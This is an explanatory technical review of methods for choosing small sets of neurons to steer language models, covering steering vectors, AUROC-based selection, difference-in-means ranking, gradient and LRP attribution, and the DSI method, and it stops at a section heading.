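# Choosing a small set of neurons for steering language models

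## What steering changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, without changing its weights. To reduce toxic replies, for example, someone collects toxic and harmless texts, measures how the model's activations differ between the two, and pushes the activations towards the harmless side each time the model produces a token (a word or part of a word). Most steering methods push every activation at the chosen place in the model. Some push only a small selection, on the theory that most of the activations have little to do with toxicity. Whether that theory is right depends on how the model stores concepts in its activations.

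### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, around thirty in the models that steering researchers usually study. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each carrying information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

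Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector after layer i is a running sum, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where a is the attention output and m the MLP output. This sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model computes the probabilities of the next token from it. The additive structure is also what makes steering so easy to do, since a steering vector is just one more term in the sum.

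Papers on steering use the word "neuron" for three different things. Arora and colleagues keep to the traditional meaning, a hidden unit of the MLP. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, mean one coordinate of an attention head's output, before the model projects that output into the residual stream. For Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, a neuron is one coordinate of the residual stream itself. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, avoid the word altogether and speak of "atomic units", because a neuron in the older sense goes with a row of a weight matrix and their unit goes with a column. "One coordinate of an activation vector" covers all of these, as long as one also states which vector. The counts differ a good deal:

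| Kind of neuron | Model | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP unit | Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Attention-head output coordinate | Qwen 3 8B | 4,096 (32 heads of 128) | 147,456 |
| Attention-head output coordinate | Gemma 3 4B | 2,048 (8 heads of 256) | 69,632 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 87,040 |

Changing one MLP neuron changes nearly every coordinate of the residual stream, because the neuron feeds into the stream through a column of the MLP's second matrix that has an entry for every coordinate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) steers with MLP neurons by scaling a neuron's column by the neuron's largest recorded activation and a strength factor, then adding the result to the model's hidden vector. Changing one coordinate of an attention head's output also changes nearly every residual-stream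 coordinate. Changing one residual-stream coordinate directly alters only that number at that layer, although every later layer then takes it as input.

### The steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts. Source examples show the behaviour to steer away from, and target examples show the behaviour to steer towards. The researcher runs the model on both, records the hidden state h (most often the residual stream at one layer) for each example, and averages within each set. The steering vector is the difference of the two averages:

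v = (mean of h over target examples) − (mean of h over source examples)

During generation the model's hidden state at that layer then becomes

h + αv

where α, a positive number, is the steering strength. If a neuron averages 0.2 on toxic texts and 0.5 on harmless ones, its entry in v is 0.3, and steering with α = 2 raises it by 0.6 at every token. Fereidouni and colleagues build such vectors at layer 15 of their two models, from 5,000 examples of each kind for toxicity and 700 of each kind for concepts such as "football" or "baby".

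This update is dense, meaning that it moves every neuron in the hidden state. Fereidouni and colleagues object that many of those neurons carry little or no information about the concept, so moving them cannot suppress the unwanted behaviour and can only disturb the model. If the averages were exact, an uninformative neuron would have the same average on both sets, and its entry in v would be zero. But the averages come from a finite sample, so the entry is usually small but not zero, and α then multiplies it. Across thousands of such neurons, the errors add up to a push in a direction unrelated to toxicity.

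Steering some neurons may make a model less accurate. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of steering one attention head in layer 27 of LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Without steering, the model answered 70.52% correctly. Steering the whole head with two earlier methods raised this to 71.56% and 73.70%. Feng and colleagues then steered one in every four of the head's 128 coordinates, each on its own. Some raised accuracy and others lowered it, and steering coordinate 84 alone gave 74.53%. Steering four helpful coordinates together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones made the result worse than with the four alone. They also found a mix of helpful and harmful coordinates in the output of an MLP.

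The best single score may be inflated, because it was picked from 32 candidates after their scores were known. That selection less easily explains the spread in scores. Feng and colleagues attribute the spread to each coordinate favouring its own set of output tokens. On a question whose answer was "yes", coordinate 84 raised the probability of "yes", while coordinates 44 and 100 raised the probability of irrelevant or wrong tokens. That explanation fits, but BoolQ has more "yes" answers than "no" answers, so a coordinate that raised the probability of "yes" regardless of the question could also improve accuracy.

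### Why a small set might not be enough

The case for acting on few neurons assumes that few neurons represent a concept, but a well-known phenomenon called superposition gives reason to doubt this. A model seems to need to represent far more features (properties of the text) than it has coordinates. It can do this by representing each feature as a direction in activation space instead of a single coordinate. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for many more than 4,096 directions that overlap only slightly, and slight overlaps cause little interference when only a few features are active at once. As a result, *SLAM* (2026) notes, an individual neuron in the residual stream represents a linear combination of many features. A single concept may also be spread across a great many neurons.

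If a concept's direction had entries of equal size in all 4,096 coordinates, steering only 64 of them would move the hidden state 1/64 as far along that direction as steering all of them at the same α. Multiplying α by 64 would restore the full movement, but the total shift would then be eight times as long as the dense one (the square root of 4,096/64), and nearly all of the extra length would come from movement in other directions. Sparse steering would therefore do more damage than dense steering for the same effect. If the direction instead had nonzero entries only in those 64 coordinates, leaving out the rest would change nothing. Real concepts fall somewhere between these two cases, and experiments are needed to find where.

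How many numbers steering changes also depends on which numbers one counts. The standard tool for separating superposed features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express a hidden state in terms of a large dictionary of features. *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its two steps. The encoder turns the hidden state h into a long list of feature activations, c = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as W₂c + b₂, where each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The paper's SAE for Llama-3-8B has 32 features for every coordinate of the residual stream, about 131,000 in all.

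Steering with an SAE feature changes a single entry of c, which is the sparsest possible intervention in the dictionary. In the residual stream, however, it adds a multiple of a whole column of W₂, and as Ernst and colleagues point out, features that are sparse in a learned dictionary are dense in neurons. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) edits a small set of SAE features instead of neurons, on the grounds that one neuron can take part in several features at once. Two papers that both report steering with a handful of units may therefore have made very different changes to the model.

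Han and colleagues translate in the other direction, from a shift in the residual stream to the MLP units that would have produced it. They hold the attention output and the previous layer's stream fixed, calculate the values the units would need to produce the new hidden state, and rank the units by proportional change. An MLP has more units than the stream has coordinates, so many different patterns of unit activity would produce the same shift, and a dense steering vector does not correspond to a single list of neurons.

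Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence that it matters where in the model the neurons are chosen. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked components by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average activation, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They needed about 100 times as many coordinates of the MLP's output as MLP units, which sit one matrix multiplication earlier. With a better estimate of effect, about 200 MLP units were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly, which is close to the number of SAE features required.

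They hypothesize that this happens because the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives training a reason to line features up with the units. This makes the units a "privileged basis". No such function acts on the coordinates of the MLP output. If so, MLP units are a good place to look for a small set of neurons, and the residual stream is an unpromising one. The experiment measured how few units are enough to preserve a grammatical behaviour, whereas changing a behaviour could need more units or fewer.

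### Measuring the effect and the cost

Every steering experiment needs to measure at least how much the behaviour changed and how much of the model's ability remains, because severely damaging a model is an easy way to stop it from writing toxic text.

The common test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Fereidouni and colleagues take 500 toxic prompts, sample ten continuations of each, and use a classifier to label each continuation as toxic or not. The toxicity rate is the percentage labelled toxic. Without steering, it is 6.52% for Gemma-3 4B and 6.42% for Qwen-3 1.7B, or a little over 300 of the 5,000 continuations for each model. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two methods is therefore a difference of five continuations.

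For other concepts, a second language model usually acts as judge. Fereidouni and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the concept's dictionary definition and ask whether the text refers to the concept. Han and colleagues have GPT-4 rate the intensity of an emotion from 1 to 10. Because the ratings shift with the order of the texts, they run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Ernst and colleagues use AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards several hundred concepts, where the judge gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. A reply that just repeats the concept's name therefore scores zero, though a simple presence test would count it as a success.

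Two measures of steering's side effects recur, both using text unrelated to the concept. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 16 roughly corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with four options per question. Fereidouni and colleagues report the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which picks up small losses that accuracy would miss. The unsteered Gemma-3 4B has a perplexity of 16.06 and an MMLU score of 0.586. AxBench's fluency rating measures whether the steered replies themselves read well, which neither test does.

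All of these numbers depend on α. A stronger push generally removes more toxicity but also reduces ability more, so a result at one strength is weak evidence of how good a method is. Comparing dense and sparse steering at equal α would be especially misleading, because the sparse version changes less in total and will tend to look both less damaging and less effective. A fairer comparison runs each method at many values of α and plots behaviour against loss of ability. One method beats another where its curve shows less toxicity at the same perplexity. Fereidouni and colleagues also summarise each curve by the lowest toxicity that any α reaches without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. For Gemma-3 4B, this means a perplexity of at most about 16.9 and an MMLU score of at least about 0.568.

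### From all neurons to a few

A method that steers few neurons scores every candidate neuron for its connection to the concept, selects those with the best scores, prunes those that contribute little, and changes the remaining neurons, known as the support. These steps can overlap. Ernst and colleagues, for example, start with the neurons that have the largest estimated effects, then jointly revise which neurons to include and how strongly to push each one, up to 50 times, because the effect of changing one neuron depends on which others have changed.

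## Scoring neurons by how well they detect the concept

The simplest way to find neurons tied to a concept is to run the model on texts with and without the concept and see which neurons respond differently. This needs little compute because it uses only recorded activations, without gradients or trial interventions. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, estimated that scoring every neuron of a GPT-2 model on 1,500 sentences takes about 37 seconds with one GPU. Such scores are limited because they measure what a neuron responds to, while steering depends on how the neuron affects the output.

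### Each neuron as a classifier

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff define a concept with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a larger set, also of at most 1,000, that do not. For each sentence, they take a neuron's highest activation over all the tokens and use it to predict whether the sentence contains the concept. Neurons that predict this better rank higher. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) had already used this criterion to define "expert units". The neurons come from several parts of the model. GPT2-L has 414,720 of them, or 11,520 per layer, which matches the combined number of outputs from the weight matrices in the attention block and the MLP.

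There is a theoretical reason to expect these neurons to steer the model as well. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | concept) ∝ p(concept | text) · p(text)

so writing about football takes a model of ordinary text, p(text), and a judge of whether a text is about football, p(concept | text). Some earlier methods supplied the judge as a separate network. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff hypothesized that the language model already contains one, made up of its expert neurons, because football words become more likely when the text so far is about football. If so, forcing those neurons to the values they usually take on football sentences should make the model continue as though it had been reading about football.

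Their examples from GPT2-L, a 2019 model, fit this. They gave it the opening "Once upon a time" and fixed the top neurons for "bird". With 40 neurons fixed, the model wrote a sentence with no bird in it. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 (0.048% of the total), it mostly repeated the word "bird".

### From average precision to AUROC

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff used average precision to measure how well a neuron detects a concept. They ranked the sentences by the neuron's activation, highest first. For each sentence that contains the concept, they computed what share of the sentences from the top of the ranking down to that one contain it. Average precision is the mean of those shares. AUROC instead measures how often the neuron is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, across all such pairs.

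Suppose two of five sentences contain the concept. One neuron ranks those two first and fourth, and another ranks them second and third. Both neurons correctly order four of the six pairs that match a sentence containing the concept with one that doesn't, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. The average precision is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75 for the first neuron and (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58 for the second. Average precision favours a neuron whose strongest responses are reliable, even if it responds weakly to other examples of the concept.

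The chance level of average precision equals the share of sentences that contain the concept, so it varies between datasets. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) used 500 toxic sentences and 2,000 harmless ones. A neuron responding at random has an average precision of about 0.2 on that set, and would have about 0.5 on a set with equal numbers of each. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, which is why they switched to AUROC. The change makes little difference to the ranking. When they zeroed the top neurons of MPT-7B, ranking by either score gave a similar trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. Because the chance level of AUROC is fixed, a researcher can set a threshold that means the same thing for every concept.

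The AurA method sets the threshold at an AUROC of 0.5 and damps each neuron above it in proportion to how far its score exceeds 0.5. About half of all uninformative neurons will score above 0.5 by chance, but damping them is nearly harmless because a neuron with an AUROC of 0.51 keeps 98% of its activation. A blunter intervention needs a stricter threshold. Zeroing every neuron above 0.5, for example, raised MPT-7B's perplexity from about 6 to more than 1,000.

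### A threshold for thousands of neurons

Fereidouni and colleagues keep a neuron only if chance cannot plausibly explain its AUROC. This "separability gate" is the static half of their method, GAPS. The other half selects which of the remaining neurons to steer at each token.

With Ns source examples and Nt target examples there are Ns·Nt pairs. Let U be the number of pairs in which the neuron is more active on the source example, so that AUROC = U/(Ns·Nt). If the neuron carries no information, every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Under that assumption U, known as the Mann–Whitney statistic, has mean Ns·Nt/2 and variance Ns·Nt(Ns + Nt + 1)/12. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives AUROC a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

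σ₀ = √[(Ns + Nt + 1) / (12·Ns·Nt)]

A neuron passes if its AUROC lies more than 7σ₀ from 0.5. For concepts such as "football", Fereidouni and colleagues have 700 examples of each kind, so σ₀ = √(1,401/5,880,000), or about 0.0154, and 7σ₀ is about 0.108. Neurons with an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61 therefore pass. The test is two-sided because a neuron can also mark a concept by being less active than usual, although AurA does not modify such neurons.

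A threshold of seven standard deviations would be far too strict for a single test, but the steered layer of Gemma-3 4B has 2,560 coordinates, and each one is tested. At the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, 5% of uninformative neurons pass by chance, which could mean up to 128 of them. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false pass at one in a thousand requires an error rate of 0.001/2,560 per neuron, or about 4 in 10 million, which corresponds to a threshold of 5.1 standard deviations.

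Fereidouni and colleagues raised the threshold from 5.1 to 7 empirically. They tried thresholds from 5 to 9 for reducing toxicity in Gemma-3 and compared the lowest toxicity rate each achieved within their limits on lost ability. The rate was 0.70% at a threshold of 5, 0.48% at 7, 0.40% at 8 and 0.62% at 9. With 5,000 continuations per setting, these rates amount to 20 to 35 toxic continuations, so the data are hardly enough to distinguish 7 from 8. The researchers then used 7 for both models and all tasks.

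A neuron that passes the test carries some information about the concept, but possibly very little. Because σ₀ shrinks as the number of examples grows, weaker neurons can pass when there is more data. For toxicity, with 5,000 examples of each kind, σ₀ is 0.0058, and a neuron passes if its AUROC is below 0.46 or above 0.54. With enough data almost every coordinate would pass, since few neurons have exactly the same distribution on both sets. Fereidouni and colleagues consider this adaptation to sample size an advantage over a fixed cutoff, but it means the same threshold can give a sparse support for one concept and a fairly dense one for another. They don't report how many coordinates pass, so we don't know how sparse the gate makes the intervention.

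### Ranking by the difference in means

Each entry in a steering vector is the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets, and it can be used as that neuron's score. Keeping the K entries that are largest in absolute value and setting the rest to zero gives the closest approximation to the dense vector possible with K neurons. These neurons are not necessarily the K best detectors, because a difference in means doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies within each set.

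If activations on both sets follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, there is an exact link between the two scores. Let X be the neuron's activation on a random example with the concept, and Y its activation on a random example without it. Their difference X − Y is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance 2s². AUROC is the probability that X − Y is positive, so

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/(s√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

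where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s is the standardised mean difference. For d = 2 the AUROC is 0.92, and for d = 0.5 it is 0.64. Run backwards, the formula shows how weak a neuron can be and still pass the GAPS test: d = 0.39 is enough with 700 examples of each kind, and d = 0.14 with 5,000.

The two rankings can disagree badly. A neuron whose average rises by 3, with a standard deviation of 12, has d = 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.57. A neuron whose average rises by only 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has d = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. Ranking by mean difference puts the first neuron far ahead. This ranking is reasonable for reproducing the dense push with fewer neurons, but poor for finding neurons specific to the concept. It also favours layers where activations are generally large.

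Wang, Yang and Peng (2024) use this ranking in SADI, the method they introduce in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*. For each training question, they run the model once with a correct answer appended and once with an incorrect one, and take the difference between the activations at the last token. They average these differences over the questions and select the K largest averages across all layers. During use, SADI multiplies each selected activation by 1 + δ, where δ is the steering strength. They tried this on whole attention heads, MLP units and coordinates of the hidden state.

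| Intervention on LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks (%) | Toxicity on ToxiGen (%) | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.85 | 49.71 | 66.50 |
| Dense, fixed vector | 68.42 | 49.71 | 60.03 |
| SADI, attention heads | 70.08 | 34.50 | 76.58 |
| SADI, MLP units | 67.24 | 17.14 | 69.71 |
| SADI, hidden-state coordinates | 66.14 | 34.43 | 25.38 |

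Wang and colleagues write that all three versions outperform the earlier methods, but only the version for heads does so on average accuracy. The two versions that select individual neurons score lower than the dense vector on this measure. On toxicity the order changes, and the MLP units do best by a wide margin.

Steering with MLP units improves accuracy more consistently than steering with hidden-state coordinates. Across three other models and three tasks, MLP units raised accuracy in eight of nine cases, while hidden-state coordinates lowered it in six. On yes/no questions, hidden-state coordinates reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71.80% to 49.43%. This agrees with Arora and colleagues, who argue that MLP units are better candidates for a small set. However, the selected hidden-state coordinates were mostly in the final layer, so the choice of layer may explain part of the drop in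 accuracy.

To test how much of the gain came from the ranking, Wang and colleagues amplified randomly chosen heads on five tasks. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the unsteered model scored 65.06%, random heads 71.87% and the top-ranked heads 79.75%. On a sentiment task, the corresponding scores were 88.63%, 91.48% and 92.20%. Random heads beat the unsteered model on all five tasks, so some of the improvement did not depend on the ranking. They did not run this check for MLP units or hidden-state coordinates.

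Multiplying also creates a problem that adding a vector avoids. Suppose a neuron averages −0.5 on correct answers and −0.8 on incorrect ones. Its difference is +0.3, so it may well rank high enough to be selected. Doubling its activation then turns −0.5 into −1.0, which is further from the correct average than −0.8 is. The ranking finds neurons whose activations differ between the two sets, but multiplying moves an activation in the right direction only if it already has the right sign.

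### Tokens, topics and sample size

All these scores require one number per neuron per text, so the neuron's activations across tokens must be combined. Taking the maximum works well when a single word carries the concept, since one strong response is enough, but it misses neurons whose activation drops when the concept is present. It also favors longer sentences, which give a neuron more chances to reach a high value. If activations at different tokens were independent, an uninformative neuron would have an AUROC of n/(n + m) on concept sentences of n tokens and other sentences of m tokens. For 30 tokens against 20, that is 0.6. Real activations within a sentence are correlated, which reduces the effect. Matching sentence lengths between the two sets would remove it.

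Wang and colleagues use the last token, which avoids this problem. They choose it because it can draw on the whole question and answer, but activations there also reflect how the text ends, in this case with the answer itself. Fereidouni and colleagues refer to the activation "extracted from" each example and do not specify the token.

The texts without the concept matter as much as the texts with it. Fereidouni and colleagues compare 700 sentences about football with 700 drawn from their other concepts (clouds, babies, churches, books, flowers and balloons). A neuron that responds to any sport would separate these two sets well. Steering it would suppress tennis along with football, but the judge checks the output only for football, so this would go undetected. Adding sentences about tennis and rugby to the second set would lower such a neuron's score. SADI's paired answers control for topic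 better because both texts in a pair contain the same question, though not on every task. For the trivia questions, Wang and colleagues used a blank as the incorrect answer, so a neuron could rank highly by responding to the presence of any answer.

Toxicity data have the same difficulty. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues took their sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled Wikipedia comments. AurA halved toxicity on average when they prompted Falcon-7B-instruct to write offensively, but when they asked for the style of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", the rate fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. They suggest that the Jigsaw sentences do not capture foolishness and lack of ethics. The classifier that measured these rates was also trained on Jigsaw data, including the 2018 edition that supplied the sentences, so the selection and the test probably miss some of the same kinds of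 toxicity. Human raters independently supported the overall effect, judging AurA's continuation less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original model's less toxic in 14%.

Small samples also let more neurons reach the top of a long ranking by chance. With 100 sentences of each kind, σ₀ is 0.041. If all 414,720 neurons of GPT2-L were uninformative and independent, the highest score would still be about 0.69. With 700 sentences of each kind, it would be about 0.57. Scoring the selected neurons again on fresh sentences shows which of them ranked highly by chance. When data are scarce, a fixed requirement of 7σ₀ can instead exclude good detectors. With fewer than 34 examples of each kind, 7σ₀ exceeds 0.5, so even a perfect detector cannot pass.

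Wang and colleagues found that 150 pairs were enough for SADI on one reasoning task. That result is for attention heads, and LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 of them. It also has 352,256 MLP units, so picking the right units from 150 pairs would be much harder.

Testing on the same data used for selection is worse than selecting with too little data. On TruthfulQA, SADI's hidden-state version raised one multiple-choice score from 51.07 to 92.90, while the share of written answers that were both true and informative fell sharply. Wang and colleagues list 817 questions for selecting neurons and 817 for testing, but the benchmark has only 817, so the selection used the correct answers to the test questions. The multiple-choice gain therefore doesn't show how well the method works on new questions.

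### Detecting a concept without causing it

An MLP neuron's AUROC is based on its activation, which depends on its incoming weights, and doesn't account for the outgoing weights through which it affects the output. Setting those outgoing weights to zero would remove the neuron's entire effect without changing its AUROC. A less extreme case is a neuron that responds to insults in the user's message and helps the model answer calmly. It would rank high as a detector of toxicity, but damping it could make the model's replies worse.

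High-ranking detectors still affect the output more often than expected by chance. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff tested this by steering neurons in groups of 30, going down the ranking. They gave GPT-2 "The nurse said that" and steered towards "man", then "The doctor said that" and steered towards "woman". In both cases the top 30 neurons raised the probability of the matching pronoun most, and the effect tended to weaken further down the ranking. It rose again for neurons 121–150 in the first case and 91–120 in the second, so some effective neurons ranked well below the top. This test used only two sentences, but *Whispering Experts* provides broader evidence. In MPT-7B, damping the top-ranked neurons cut toxicity by up to a factor of 2.3, while damping random sets raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged.

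Removing a concept has proved harder than inducing it. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff found that setting expert neurons to zero did not remove the concept from the text. Redundancy could explain this. If many neurons detect birds, forcing a few of them on may be enough to make the model write about birds, but switching off the same few leaves the others active. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues later had some success reducing toxicity by zeroing neurons, provided that they tuned the number of neurons to each model.

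The GAPS experiments directly test whether neurons that detect a concept weakly can be dropped without making steering less effective. Fereidouni and colleagues started from CAST and DSAS, two methods that decide at each token whether or how strongly to apply a dense vector, and dropped every neuron that failed the separability test. This improved the suppression of toxicity with both methods on both models, and of concepts such as "football" on Qwen-3. On Gemma-3, though, references to the concepts rose from 64.66% to 69.88% of the unsteered level with CAST, and from 67.96% to 71.28% with DSAS. The concept tests had 700 examples of each kind, and so a much stricter cutoff than the toxicity tests, which had 5,000. The stricter cutoff may have removed many neurons that each detect the concept weakly but matter together, although the better result on Qwen-3 under the same cutoff is evidence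 against this explanation.

A score based on detection can also miss neurons that would steer well. A neuron may have nearly the same activation on both sets of texts and still change the output greatly when its activation is changed, because its outgoing weights increase the probability of tokens related to the concept. Finding such a neuron requires an attribution score, which estimates the neuron's effect on the output.

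## Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect on the output is to change its activation and run the model again. Researchers call this activation patching when the new value comes from a run on another prompt. Testing every neuron this way takes a separate run for each neuron on each prompt, or nearly 15 million runs for 100 prompts and the 147,456 attention-head coordinates of Qwen 3 8B. Attribution scores avoid this by using gradients to estimate the effects of all the neurons at once.

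### Gradient times change

Let L be the logit of the desired output token, the raw score that the model converts into the token's probability. The gradient ∂L/∂aᵢ is the rate at which L rises as neuron i's activation rises. If steering changes that activation by Δᵢ, the estimate is

effect on L ≈ (∂L/∂aᵢ) · Δᵢ

This first-order estimate treats the response as a straight line with the slope at the starting point. Δᵢ can be the difference between the neuron's average activations on target and source examples. A single backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for every neuron. According to *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), the whole computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

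Suppose neuron A has a gradient of 0.8 and a difference in means of 0.5, while neuron B has a gradient of −0.3 and a difference in means of 2.0. Ranking by difference in means would favour B. But moving B to its target average changes the logit by an estimated −0.3 × 2.0 = −0.6, which works against the desired token, while moving A to its target average changes the logit by an estimated 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4. Moving B by the same amount in the opposite direction would raise the logit by an estimated 0.6, but it would also take B's activation further from the values it has on target examples.

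The score correctly gives zero to a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, because its gradient is zero. It also gives zero to a neuron with the same average activation on source and target examples, however strongly that neuron affects the output. Scoring by the gradient alone would identify such a neuron, but the researcher would then need another way to decide how much to change its activation.

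A method that needs less compute, direct logit attribution, counts only what a component adds directly to the final logit and ignores how later layers transform its output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that the two methods work about equally well for choosing attention heads to steer. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse and made the model's output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering the heads that direct logit attribution rejected was even worse. Direct logit attribution may be less reliable for neurons in early layers, because more of their effect passes through later layers.

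The choice of token also matters. If the model must choose between answers identified as A and B, a neuron can score highly by promoting a letter regardless of what the answer means. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines this by changing which identifier goes with which answer after building the steering vector. A direction computed from the gradients of the identifiers' logits favoured the original identifier even more strongly than the usual difference-in-means vector did. The two directions differed substantially, with an average cosine similarity of 0.329.

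### Why raw gradients mislead

A gradient is exact only for tiny changes, and steering makes large ones. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares gradient-based estimates with the measured effects of patching connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as the measured effects. In the case the paper examines closely, the response was steep at first and then flattened, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too large an estimate. Gradients also become noisy in deep networks.

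Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining a network's output, addresses some of these problems. It changes the rules of the backward pass but not the forward pass, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as computing gradients through a "replacement model" that produces the same outputs as the original. Three of its changes matter for transformers.

Before each block, the model normalises the residual stream x by dividing it by a number σ that measures its overall size. Doubling x also doubles σ, so the normalised vector stays the same. Gradient times activation, summed over the coordinates of x, is therefore zero no matter how much the output depends on x. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats σ as a constant, so the sum no longer has to be zero and can reflect that dependence.

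LRP also changes the slope used for the nonlinear function in the MLP. The SiLU function, g(a) = a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at a ≈ −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the input appears to have no effect when judged by the raw gradient, even though setting it to zero would change the output by about 0.28. LRP instead uses g(a)/a, the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, which is about 0.22 here. This exactly predicts the effect of setting the input to zero, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate for changes to other values, which steering usually involves.

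The remaining change applies where gated MLPs and attention multiply two activations, u and w. Gradient times activation assigns uw to each, so the two contributions add up to twice the actual output. LRP assigns uw/2 to each.

Jafari and colleagues tested how well these changes work. They gave models prompts such as "Then, Tom and Mary went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", and compared the estimated effects with the measured ones over 100 pairs of prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with raw gradients and 0.956 with LRP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. They summed the scores over all the coordinates of a component before comparing them, so the test shows that LRP finds influential components, which is easier than finding influential neurons within them.

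### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst and colleagues use LRP gradients, which they describe as robustified, in their method Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI). To find neurons that make a model translate English words into French, for example, they run the model on 100 prompts with ten solved translations before the question and 100 with only the question. For each neuron i, dᵢ is its average activation on the prompts with solved translations minus its average on the prompts without them. DSI adds sᵢdᵢ to the neuron's activation, where the strength sᵢ is zero for every neuron outside the selected set (the support). On a question-only prompt, a strength of 1 moves the neuron, on average, to the activation it would have had with the solved translations.

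DSI starts by multiplying each neuron's robustified gradient by dᵢ. It gives the n neurons with the largest estimated effects a strength of 1 and sets the rest to zero. It then searches for strengths that maximise f(s), a measure of how well the steered model produces the right answers, while allowing at most n of them to differ from zero. In its simplest form, each step of the search is

s ← topₙ(s + γ∇f(s))

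where γ is the step size and topₙ keeps the n strengths that are largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero. Suppose n is 2 and neurons A, B and C have strengths 1, 1 and 0. If the gradient step changes these to 1.4, 0.3 and 0.6, DSI drops B and brings in C. The same step therefore revises both the set and the strengths. Because the search can settle on a mediocre set, Ernst and colleagues run it ten times, nine of them from random starting strengths, with up to 50 steps per run.

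Refinement is worthwhile because the effects of separate neurons do not simply add up. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that computes x² by copying x along two paths and multiplying the copies. One intervention adds δ₁ to x before the paths split, and another adds δ₂ to one of the copies. Together they change the output by

2xδ₁ + δ₁² + xδ₂ + δ₁δ₂

The last term appears only when both interventions are present. With x = 1 and δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.5, the true change is 2.0. Separate first-order estimates give 1.0 for δ₁ and 0.5 for δ₂, or 1.5 in total. Re-estimating the effect of δ₁ with δ₂ in place gives 1.25, which raises the total to 1.75. Attention and gated MLPs contain many such products, and nonlinear functions create interactions between neurons in different layers.

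Single neurons also respond nonlinearly. Ernst and colleagues found that the best strength varies substantially from neuron to neuron, even in units of dᵢ. A shared steering strength α, as in ordinary dense steering, is therefore too strong for some neurons and too weak for others. Refinement also changed which neurons DSI steered, and a substantial fraction of the neurons in the final sets were not among the top first-order neurons. The total strength of the refined interventions was not consistently higher, so greater strength does not explain their better results.

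### Twelve tasks with 64 neurons

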